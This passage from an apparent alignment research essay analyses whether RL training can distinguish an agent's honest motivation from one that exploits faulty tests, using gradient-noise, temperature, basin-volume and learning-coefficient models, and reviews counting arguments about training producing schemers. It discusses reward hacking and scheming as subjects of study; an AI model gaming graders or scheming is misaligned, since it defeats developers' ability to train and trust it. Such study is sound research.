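$$\sigma^2\left[q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2\right] = \sigma^2 q(1-q).$$

Averaging over a batch of $n$ episodes divides the variance by $n$. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update, the average push divided by its random spread, is then

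$$\text{SNR} = \frac{q(1-q)\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}} = \frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

In the coding example this ratio is 0.105 when the agent is equally likely to act on either motivation, and 0.021 when it acts on B in 1% of episodes. A researcher would get the same ratios by splitting the batch by motivation and comparing the two average rewards, with 500 episodes of each kind at $q=0.5$, and ten with B and 990 with A at $q=0.01$. The update is therefore close to the comparison on separate episodes, even though the agent with B differs from the agent with A in only 1% of them.

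If the average reward were 0.6 and the developer subtracted no baseline, the ratio at $q=0.5$ would be 0.047, and the run would need five times as many updates for the same precision.

Rare behaviour is hard to reinforce because few samples contain it. *SPEED-RL* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model fails or passes every attempt at a task and the gradient from that task is exactly zero. In the coding example with $q=0.01$ and groups of eight attempts, about 92% of the groups on tasks with faulty tests would contain no attempt by an agent acting on B, so there would be no successful exploit to compare with the rest. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in control problems that can be analysed exactly, where noise typically grew relative to signal as the policy approached the best one and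 became less random, in some cases without limit. These systems were far simpler than a language model, but the one-parameter policy has the same problem near $q=0$ and near $q=1$.

The formula also shows how misleading an overall noise scale can be. Here the directional noise scale is

$$n_u = \frac{\sigma^2}{q(1-q)\Delta^2},$$

or 90,000 episodes at $q=0.5$. Suppose the agent has a second parameter of the same kind, which controls whether it runs the tests before submitting its work, and that doing so adds 0.05 to its average reward. That parameter has a noise scale of 144 episodes. Someone who measured the simple noise scale for both parameters together would get about 290, and might conclude that a batch of 1,000 was comfortably large. It is large for learning to run the tests, but 90 times too small for an update to show clearly which motivation earns more.

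### Whether the motivation shows in every episode

The figure of 0.105 depends on the assumption that the choice between A and B changes something the agent does in every episode. This would be true of an agent that begins its written reasoning with either "I'll do what the user asked" or "I'll work out how the grader scores this". The update after each episode would make those opening words more or less likely, even after the 99% of episodes where the choice didn't affect the reward, so those episodes would add noise to $\theta$ but no signal.

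If the two motivations instead lead to exactly the same words and actions in 99% of episodes, the slope with respect to $\theta$ is zero there, and only the ten distinguishing episodes in each batch count. The signal-to-noise ratio at $q=0.5$ rises to about

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2 \times \sqrt{10}}{0.3} \approx 1.05,$$

which is ten times as high, and at $q=0.01$ it is about 0.2. The average push on $\theta$ is the same as before.

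Pernot and Retault prove a similar result for the turns within an episode. They call a turn critical if the agent's choice affects the chances of each possible reward, and routine if it doesn't. For example, a coding agent's decision about which file to change is critical, but it may not matter whether the agent then runs all the tests or only the failing one. GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same credit, so the routine turns add noise that cancels only on average. A method that credited each turn perfectly would have a signal-to-noise ratio higher by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the share of critical turns. In an artificial environment where they could set $\rho$ exactly, this law accounted for 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range of $\rho$. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because no real method assigns credit perfectly, and a model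 that has become nearly deterministic on routine turns already adds less noise there.

If these models are any guide, a motivation that an agent spells out in its reasoning every time could be harder for training to act on than one that shows only in rare actions with large effects on reward. Either could produce a loss gap of 0.002, so the gap and the standard deviation of reward don't determine the noise on their own. The noise also depends on where in the agent's behaviour the motivation shows.

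### Noise over many updates

A ratio of 0.1 sounds like proof that training can't tell A from B. *SPEED-RL* gives a reason for thinking so, since a single update with a ratio near zero brings negligible expected improvement. But random pushes partly cancel over many updates while consistent ones add up, as McCandlish and colleagues point out in explaining why training with small batches works at all. If $q$ stays fixed, $T$ updates multiply the total push by $T$ and its random spread by $\sqrt{T}$, and the ratio for the run so far is

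$$\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\Delta\sqrt{nT}}{\sigma}.$$

The ratio reaches 2 after about 360 of the 10,000 updates at $q=0.5$, and after about 9,100 at $q=0.01$. These counts assume that $q$ stays fixed, but it changes if the updates work. The ratio also doesn't measure how far the log-odds move.

Batch size and number of updates appear in the formula only as the product $nT$, the total number of episodes. A developer could split the same ten million episodes into 100,000 updates of 100 each. Each update would be about three times noisier, but the evidence from the run would be the same. This is a serious problem for any definition of slack based on the noise in one update, because the developer could change the amount of slack just by splitting the data differently.

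Some evidence suggests that large RL runs behave this way. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts. When the learning rate was raised with the square root of the batch size, the runs had approximately the same learning curve as a function of the number of responses. With a fixed learning rate, runs with larger batches learned more slowly. Similar learning curves don't establish that the models learned the same motivation, and a reward difference of 0.002 would be hard to see on such a plot. Still, the result makes it less plausible that slack depends on batch size alone.

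Averaging removes only random error. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that usually trains a second network, a critic, to predict future reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the versions with a critic had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, but their updates were always less well aligned with the true gradient. A consistent error in direction grows with $T$, as the signal does, so more updates won't average it out. With a true gap of 0.002, a small error of this kind could favour either motivation for the whole run, which would look like selection even though reward didn't cause it.

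### Recent measurements in language models

Most direct measurements of gradient noise in language models come from pretraining. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports noise scales from 433 runs, including language models with 22 million to a billion parameters, each trained on up to 20 billion tokens (word fragments). The scale reached about a million tokens by the end of the language-model runs. Models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss, and larger models reached higher values mainly because their loss fell further. However, multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 changed the measured scale nearly tenfold for the same model and data.

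Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested whether the noise scale predicts the largest useful batch size. They continued training from checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes, and looked for the point where the loss got worse. The largest harmless batch size rose from near zero at the start of training and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated this size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale was too low for language models, though by much less. They used a stricter definition of the useful limit, which may explain part of the disagreement.

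Even the better method is too coarse for the question about motivations. Merrill and colleagues counted two losses as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01, a tolerance they chose arbitrarily. Two candidate motivations whose losses differed by 0.002 would therefore count as equal. There are even fewer measurements in RL. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the noise scale grew with the length and complexity of the task, which suggests that long agentic tasks are noisy, but the experiments used control problems with one training run per setting. All of these figures describe the gradient as a whole. To use the noise definition on a real model, someone would have to measure the gradient along the direction that separates two motivations.

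### Noise as temperature

Some researchers describe training the way physicists describe particles in a warm container, with loss as the energy and minibatch noise as the heat. The particles mostly stay near the lowest energy, but heat keeps knocking them up to higher ones. This view is appealing because it would let us calculate, from the loss gap between two solutions, the odds of finding the model at one rather than the other.

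Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out the mathematics for stochastic gradient descent, the basic optimiser, which moves the parameters against the minibatch gradient by an amount proportional to the learning rate. At a constant learning rate, the parameters approach a minimum of the loss and then keep bouncing around it. Consider one parameter $x$ with loss $L = \frac{1}{2}ax^2$, learning rate $\eta$ and gradient variance $c$ per example. Noise spreads $x$ out while the slope pulls it back, and the two balance when the variance of $x$ is $\eta c/(2an)$. The resulting distribution is

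$$P(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L(x)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{\eta c}{2n}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ rises with the learning rate divided by the batch size. If this formula also held across the whole landscape, the odds of training settling in the lower of two equally wide valleys would be $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is their loss gap. For the gap of 0.002 in the coding example, the odds would be about 1.1 to 1 at a temperature of 0.02, 2.7 to 1 at 0.002, and 22,000 to 1 at 0.0002. Slack would then be the temperature, since gaps much smaller than $\tau$ would barely affect which valley training settled in.

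Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, suggested that trained networks do well on new data because noise drives the parameters towards minima with high Bayesian evidence, a measure that penalises narrow minima. Their noise level was approximately $\eta N/n$, where $N$ is the size of the training set, and they predicted that the best batch size would rise in proportion to both the learning rate and $N$. Their experiments agreed with the prediction, but McCandlish and colleagues didn't see the dependence on dataset size in their own.

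The temperature formula doesn't include the number of updates, although that number mattered a great deal for the one-parameter policy. In a valley, the slope keeps pulling the parameters back, so the effect of an old update fades. Nothing pulls $\theta$ back in the one-parameter policy, so small pushes accumulate for as long as the run lasts. Longer training therefore reduces slack in the one-parameter policy but not in the valley, and it is an open question which description fits a real model's motivations.

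The gradient noise scale rises when the temperature falls. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the temperature by a factor of 16 during a run, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then returned to about its old value when they restored the settings. At a lower temperature, the parameters sit closer to the bottom of the valley, where the gradient is small compared with its random variation. Reducing the learning rate lowers the temperature, so it would reduce slack as defined by temperature but increase slack as defined by the noise scale.

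### Why the temperature view may fail

The formula for $\tau$ contains $c$, the noise in one direction. With many parameters, the exponential holds only if $c$ is the same in every direction, because otherwise each direction has its own temperature. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives the exact final distribution for a model in which stochastic gradient descent ends up on a one-dimensional line in a high-dimensional space. The exponential formula gives every region some probability, but almost all regions actually have zero. A temperature measured from the noise in coding ability might therefore be irrelevant to the direction between A and B.

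A run may also end long before the parameters settle. Mandt and colleagues assume that the parameters lie close to one minimum, where the loss looks like a bowl and the noise is roughly constant. They say that these assumptions often fail in the early phase, when the optimiser is still searching, and that little can then be said in general. If A and B correspond to different valleys, the model's motivation may depend mostly on this early phase. Noise can later move the parameters between valleys, but the time this takes typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Even within a valley, the parameters settle slowest along nearly flat directions, and a tiny loss gap probably means such a direction.

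The optimiser also affects how the temperature depends on batch size and learning rate. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which rescales each component of the gradient according to its recent size. A developer who quadruples the batch can keep the temperature constant by quadrupling the learning rate with plain stochastic gradient descent, but theory suggests doubling it with Adam. Aach and colleagues found nearly identical noise trajectories under that rule for Adam. McCandlish and colleagues found that the simpler ratio of learning rate to batch size worked in a test with Adam, but they changed the settings for only 100 to 1,500 updates, and by their own estimate Adam needs around 1,000 to adjust its rescaling fully.

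Temperature can still be a useful summary. Aach and colleagues found that runs with well-chosen settings had consistent noise scales at different batch sizes, as the temperature view predicts. But the evidence doesn't support putting $\Delta = 0.002$ into $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ and treating the result as the odds that a model has learned B.

### What happens in a tie

When the loss gap is exactly zero, as with the model that wants gold coins and the model that wants gold things, we might expect the noise to push equally in both directions. This need not be so. Consider a long valley in two dimensions with loss

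$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(y)x^2.$$

Every point with $x=0$ has zero loss, whatever the value of $y$. The function $h(y)$ describes how steep the sides are at each point along this valley. Noise keeps moving $x$ away from zero, which creates a slope of $\frac{1}{2}h'(y)x^2$ in the $y$ direction. Since $x^2$ is never negative, this slope always pushes $y$ towards smaller $h$, where the valley is wider. The parameters therefore drift steadily towards the wider part, even though the noise in $x$ is not biased in either direction.

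Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a result of this kind for networks trained with random errors added to the labels. After such a network fits its data, it drifts towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described this drift more generally and showed that it takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ updates. At a learning rate of $\eta = 0.001$, that is a million updates, though the constants could change the figure a lot. Much of this drift might never happen in a run of 10,000 updates.

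The effect of minibatch noise also depends on the kind of tie. If two motivations, and everything on the line between them, have the same loss on every example, minibatch sampling produces no noise along that line. The drift then depends on noise in other directions, as it did in the valley. If the motivations tie only on average, with one doing better on some examples and the other on others, each minibatch pushes directly towards one or the other. The coding agent that gained 0.2 on faulty tests and lost 0.002 everywhere else was nearly in this position, with an average gap of only 0.00002. In RL, even a perfect tie produces noise if the two motivations lead the agent to write or do different things, because a lucky reward reinforces whatever the agent happened to do. In the one-parameter policy, for example, $\theta$ takes a random walk when $\Delta=0$.

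### The precedent in population genetics

Biologists faced much the same problem when they asked how small an advantage natural selection can act on. In a finite population, a gene variant can spread or disappear by luck, a process they call genetic drift. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability that a variant eventually spreads to every member. For a variant with initial frequency $f$ and selective advantage $s$ per copy, in a population where each individual carries two copies of the gene, it is

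$$P_{\text{fix}} = \frac{1-e^{-4N_e s f}}{1-e^{-4N_e s}},$$

where $N_e$ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. If $s$ is zero, the formula reduces to $f$. For a variant that starts in half of the gene copies, the probability of taking over is 55% when $N_e s = 0.1$, 88% when $N_e s = 1$ and above 99.99% when $N_e s = 5$.

An advantage of one in 10,000 therefore has almost no effect in a population of 1,000 but practically decides the outcome in a population of a million. *Slightly Deleterious Mutant Substitutions in Evolution* (Ohta, 1973) used this to argue that mildly harmful mutations can spread in small populations. Ohta's nearly neutral theory treats selection weaker than about $1/N_e$ as having little effect on which variants survive. This is a clear example of slack as a comparison between an advantage and noise,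 in which a variant's probability of spreading through the population rises smoothly with its advantage instead of jumping at a threshold.

Batch size is a little like population size, since increasing either makes each step less random. But in a population, selection can average out the noise only until drift eliminates one of the variants. In the one-parameter policy, $q$ never reaches exactly zero, though it can get close enough to have a similar effect. An agent that acts on B once in 10,000 episodes does so about once every ten updates. If it stayed at that rate, the accumulated push towards B after all 10,000 updates would be only about a fifth of the noise.

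## Slack as volume in parameter space

When selection is too weak to matter, a gene variant's chance of taking over equals its initial frequency under Kimura's formula, so the more common variant usually takes over. Similarly, if two motivations have nearly the same loss, the model may end up with whichever one corresponds to more parameter settings. Under the volume definition, a run has slack between two motivations when the difference in the number of settings can outweigh the difference in loss.

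Suppose the region of parameter space where a network acts on A is a million times larger than the region where it acts on B, and the loss is the same in both. A search that favours neither region would end in A about a million times as often as in B. If B has a slightly lower loss, the search is more likely to end in B than in A only if that advantage raises the odds of B relative to A by more than a factor of a million.

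### Basin volume

The basin volume of a behaviour is the amount of parameter space in which a network behaves that way, weighted by how likely initialisation is to land there. This equals the probability that a randomly initialised network has the behaviour before training.

A toy network with 100 parameters shows why people expect volume to favour simple behaviour. Behaviour A requires ten parameters to lie in narrow ranges, and the other 90 can have any value. Initialisation puts each of the ten in its range with probability 1/100, so the basin volume of A is $10^{-20}$. Behaviour B requires eleven parameters to lie in such ranges, so its volume is $10^{-22}$, a hundred times smaller.

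The numbers are far more extreme in real networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how likely random initialisation is to produce a network whose predictions nearly match those of the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters. The probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Slack depends only on the ratio between two volumes, but that ratio could also be enormous at this scale.

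### The local learning coefficient

The volume around a solution depends on how much extra loss we tolerate. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $c$ of the solution's. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the volume typically shrinks as a power of it:

$$V(c) \approx K c^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. A lower $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks more slowly and, in this theory, that the solution is simpler.

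With one parameter $x$ and loss $x^2$, the settings whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt{c}$ and $\sqrt{c}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $x^4$, the loss is flatter near the minimum and $\lambda = 1/4$. If $c$ falls by a factor of 10,000, the first region becomes 100 times smaller and the second only ten times smaller. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. If the loss curves upwards in all $N$ directions, $\lambda = N/2$, the maximum. A difference of 50 in $\lambda$ is therefore like 100 more parameters to set precisely.

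The volume also depends on the constant $K$, which $\lambda$ leaves out. This may be a serious omission. Scherlis and Belrose measured how the volume around Pythia shrank as they required a closer match to its predictions, and found an exponent consistent with $N/2$. If A and B both had $\lambda = N/2$, any difference in their volumes would come from $K$. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the exponent was high because they compared predictions instead of losses, or because they weighted the volume by a bell-shaped initialisation distribution.

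### Free energy and the crossover

Singular learning theory combines loss and volume using Bayesian inference. Start with the initialisation distribution $\varphi$ as the prior. Each new example multiplies the weight of a parameter setting $w$ by the probability that the network with that setting gave to the example. If the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and $\ell_n(w)$ is its average over $n$ examples, the weight after $n$ examples is $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}$ times the prior. The total weight of the region around a solution is

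$$Z_n = \int e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Settings whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the solution's lose most of their weight. The rest occupy a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, so $Z_n$ is roughly $e^{-n\ell}n^{-\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the loss of the solution itself. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

$$F = n\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

plus smaller terms, which include the effect of $K$. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

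Suppose B has the lower loss, by a gap $\Delta$, and A has the lower $\lambda$. The log-odds of B are then

$$\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = n\Delta - (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

B becomes more probable than A once $n\Delta$ exceeds $(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$. The first term grows in proportion to the amount of data and the second only with its logarithm, so with enough data the solution with lower loss is always more probable. Until then, the simpler solution is more probable despite its higher loss.

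The gap of 0.002 in the coding example is a difference in reward, but the formula needs a difference in log-loss, so we assume the gap is 0.002 nats per example (nats are the unit for natural logarithms). We also assume that $\lambda_B - \lambda_A = 50$ and that every episode counts as a full, independent example, which probably overstates the evidence in an RL run.

| Examples | A's advantage from volume (nats) | B's advantage with a gap of 0.002 | B's advantage with a gap of 0.00001 |
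|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 200 | 1 |
| 320,000 | 634 | 640 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 806 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 92 million | 917 | 184,000 | 920 |

With a gap of 0.002, B overtakes A after about 320,000 examples, which is 320 of the run's 10,000 updates. With a gap of 0.00001, B would need about 92 million examples, but the run has only 10 million, so A remains more probable at the end.

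The largest gap that volume can outweigh after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n}{n},$$

which serves as a measure of slack. In the coding example it is about 0.00008 at the end of the run. Unlike slack defined by a fixed temperature, it keeps shrinking as the run gets longer.

These results depend on the assumed difference of 50. If B had the lower $\lambda$ as well as the lower loss, volume would not favor A. If the two volumes differed as much as Pythia's figure allows, training might never reach the crossover. A 1% difference in the exponent of 360 million is about 8.3 million nats, and a loss gap of 0.002 would need more than four billion examples to overcome it.

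The formula also predicts an implausibly sudden change. Near the crossover, the odds go from 20 to 1 against B to 20 to 1 in its favour within about 3,300 examples, or just over three updates. Training continues from the network it already has, so an agent that had acted on A for 300 updates would probably need more than three to switch to B. The predicted speed would make sense if each update drew a new network from the posterior.

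### A transformer that changed its solution

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of crossover in real training in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs of $x$ and $y$. Each $x$ was a list of eight random numbers, and each $y$ was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights defined the task and stayed the same throughout a sequence. The transformer wasn't given the weights, so it had to work them out from the earlier pairs to predict the next $y$.

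The researchers varied the number of distinct tasks in the training data from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a transformer on an unlimited supply of new tasks. A transformer can learn two kinds of solution. The general solution, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the pairs and works on tasks the transformer has never seen. The memorising solution compares the pairs with the training tasks and averages the tasks that fit. Memorising gives a lower training loss for any finite number of tasks, but its advantage shrinks as that number grows. Carroll and colleagues expected that memorising more tasks would also require a higher $\lambda$.

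The free energy formula then predicts three kinds of run, and the researchers found all of them. With very few tasks, the transformers went straight to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached the general solution and then moved to the memorising one, so their loss on unfamiliar tasks fell and then rose again. This reversal came later with more tasks, after about 2,600 updates with 16 tasks and 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more, the transformers moved to the general solution and stayed there until training ended at 150,000 updates. Those with 182 or 256 tasks ended up somewhere in between.

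The measured values of $\lambda$ partly supported this explanation. Among transformers that ended with the memorising solution, $\lambda$ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for the general solution at about the number of tasks where the detour began to appear. With fewer tasks, memorising had both the lower loss and the lower $\lambda$, so the formula gave no reason to expect a detour. But the rise levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest the transformers may have learned only an incomplete version of the memorising solution.

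Carroll and colleagues tested the formula qualitatively, comparing it with the direction of the trends, but didn't use the measured $\lambda$ to predict when a transformer would switch. They also took $\lambda$ from the end of training, although a different solution may have governed the earlier stages. When they tracked $\lambda$ during training, it rose sharply around the time of the switch in some runs, as the explanation predicts, but in others they saw no clear sign of this.

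The biggest difficulty is that the transformers with 362 or more tasks never switched to memorising, although the formula implies that they eventually should. The network might be too small to memorise so many tasks well enough, or the run might have been too short. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the transformers had become less flexible. In similar transformers, many internal weights had collapsed towards zero at about this stage, which could make later changes difficult. Or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian formula. The solution with the higher loss was still in place after more than 150 million sequences, and we can't tell from the experiment whether volume kept it there or the transformer had become stuck.

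Changes from a complex solution to a simpler one need a different explanation. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and later moves to a simpler solution that has the same training loss but also works on new data. The two main terms of the free energy would favour the simpler solution from the start. Carroll and colleagues say the smaller terms might explain the delay, but researchers understand those less well than $\lambda$.

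### Whether gradient descent follows volume

The free energy describes a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, but gradient descent may have its own biases. Smith and Le explain that if the temperature view were exact, training at one particular temperature would produce such draws. Real training doesn't fit that view exactly, so the question is how good the approximation is.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found surprisingly close agreement. In one experiment, they trained a network a million times from different random starting points to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. The network could have labelled these images in any of about $10^{30}$ ways while still fitting the training data.

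The researchers then estimated how often each labelling would appear if they drew the parameters at random and kept only networks that fitted the training data. They used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other datasets, architectures and optimisers, including Adam. They concluded that the main preference comes from the architecture and that the optimiser makes a smaller difference.

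A factor of ten is tiny compared with the full range of volumes, which spans hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it could turn even odds between two motivations of similar volume into ten to one. The experiment also compared labellings of ordinary images, whereas two motivations can agree on all ordinary inputs and differ only in unusual situations. And because every network fitted the training data perfectly, Mingard and colleagues didn't test whether a larger volume can compensate for a worse fit.

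Later experiments gave conflicting results. In one, researchers drew random parameters until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. In another, with more data, typical low-loss networks often did at least as well as carefully trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, whose weights could only be $+1$ or $-1$. They used a counting method from physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new images.

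With 30 training images of digits, a typical parameter setting in their basic network scored 28.5% on new images, while gradient descent scored 58.7%. With 600 training images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The difference was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures on both datasets, although in one case it grew between 300 and 600.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume matters more as the amount of data grows. This is encouraging for applying the volume definition to large runs, but with 600 images gradient descent still scored 5 to 14 percentage points above the typical accuracy. The number of settings falls steeply on either side of that accuracy, so gradient descent reliably found networks that random sampling would almost never produce. In these experiments it was biased towards networks that did better on new data, but that doesn't show whether it would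 be biased towards A or B in a coding agent. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

A weaker version of the volume hypothesis might be enough for predicting motivations. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior, but they find it plausible that the probability of reaching a basin is proportional to its volume, even if the distribution within each basin differs from the posterior. Basin volumes could then predict the odds between A and B, but only if A and B lay in different basins.

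Scherlis and Belrose tested a related prediction, that a "poisoned" image classifier would have a smaller volume than a normally trained one. They trained a network of 3.4 million parameters to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. Its volume was smaller than the normal network's by the end of training, but larger for much of it, apparently because the poisoning slowed its learning. The final difference fits the hypothesis that ordinary training is unlikely to reach such networks because they are rare, but it doesn't rule out some other bias in gradient descent.

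They also suggest that optimisers like Adam may weaken the effect of volume. Simple functions have large volumes because many changes to the parameters leave their behaviour unchanged. An optimiser that rescales its steps can partly counteract this effect, since it takes larger steps along parameters that affect the loss less. The correlations that Mingard and colleagues found with Adam suggest that the effect persists in small networks, but they don't establish whether it also persists in a long RL run on a large language model.

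### What happens when parameters are rescaled

Volume depends on the units in which we measure parameters. This led to an influential objection to the popular idea that networks do well on new data when they lie in flat regions of the loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that one can make many networks arbitrarily sharper without changing what they compute.

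Consider a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by $w_2$. If we divide $w_1$ by ten and multiply $w_2$ by ten, the output stays the same for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and the correct output is also 1, so the loss is

$$L = (w_1w_2 - 1)^2.$$

Both $(1, 1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ have zero loss, but the curvature in the $w_1$ direction is $2w_2^2$, which is 2 at the first point and 200 at the second. Someone who used flatness to predict how the two networks behave on new data would get different answers, even though the networks compute the same function.

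The objection is strongest against measures of flatness at a single point. The total volume of a behaviour includes both of these points, so it doesn't matter which one we start from. Without weighting, though, that volume can be infinite, as it is in this example, where the region of low loss follows the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ forever. Scherlis and Belrose found infinite volumes in real networks too, for instance because the weights attached to unused pixels had no effect. Weighting by the initialisation distribution makes the volume finite. It also makes the choice of units irrelevant, because the probability of drawing a network with a given behaviour is the same whatever coordinates we use for the parameters.

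The learning coefficient $\lambda$ avoids the problem in another way, because a smooth change of coordinates multiplies small volumes near a solution by a roughly constant factor, which changes $K$ but not the exponent $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ at both points.

Other researchers have tried to fix the definition of flatness. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) accepts that rescaling can distort simple measures of sharpness, but reports that more careful measures have correlated well with performance on new data. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure that stays the same when the network is reparameterised. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) concludes that different definitions of flatness can lead to very different conclusions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on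 Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that in artificial tasks both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly.

I think the objection has a good answer for the definition of volume, but that answer leaves a problem for prediction. Gradient descent depends on scale. A step with a given learning rate changes the network's output far more from near $(0.1, 10)$ than from near $(1, 1)$, and it may overshoot the minimum. A measure that ignores scale can't capture any resulting bias toward particular solutions. If that bias is strong, training could still be much more likely to reach one solution than another with the same $\lambda$ and basin volume.

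### Counting goals

Carlsmith makes an argument similar to a volume argument in his report. A model that performs well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training would help it achieve nearly all of them. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admitted this version was "not especially principled".

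Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost every function that answers those 992 problems correctly gets most of the others wrong. If training were equally likely to pick any of these functions, the network would have failed on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

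They blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Likewise, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it.

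Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended a version of the counting argument that counts parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this version correctly predicts that networks can generalise. It also defines a random network as one drawn from the initialisation distribution. Belrose and Scherlis later tried to measure volumes of this kind.

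Under this version, the number of possible goals still matters, but less than the original argument suggests. The total volume of schemers is the sum of the volumes for each goal, so a million goals of equal volume add only $\log(10^6) \approx 13.8$ nats to the log-odds of scheming compared with a single goal. If schemers' loss were higher by 0.002, this would cancel out after about 6,900 examples. After ten million examples, it would take about $10^{350}$ such goals to make up for a $\lambda$ that is higher by 50.

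There might be enough complicated goals to make up for the small share of parameter space that each one has. One commenter imagined a model that stores its goal in one place, and supposed that training left random bits there. If the goal takes up $k$ bits, each particular goal has a share of only $2^{-k}$, but there are $2^k$ of them, so their total share doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. A model that must have one specific goal, such as being helpful, needs the right bits in that place. On this view, counting many complicated goals and favouring one simple rule ("use whatever is there") amount to the same argument.

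The argument therefore depends on whether models have anything like a separate place for a goal. Belrose and Pope doubt it. They think a model learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that "goal" is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, training on the behaviour also shapes the goal, and there are no unused bits for a random goal to occupy. They also argue that a network that could specialise would be less efficient if it kept a general mechanism for pursuing goals. Their opponents reply that very capable systems will need to plan towards goals anyway, so this inefficiency shouldn't count against schemers in particular. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 25%.

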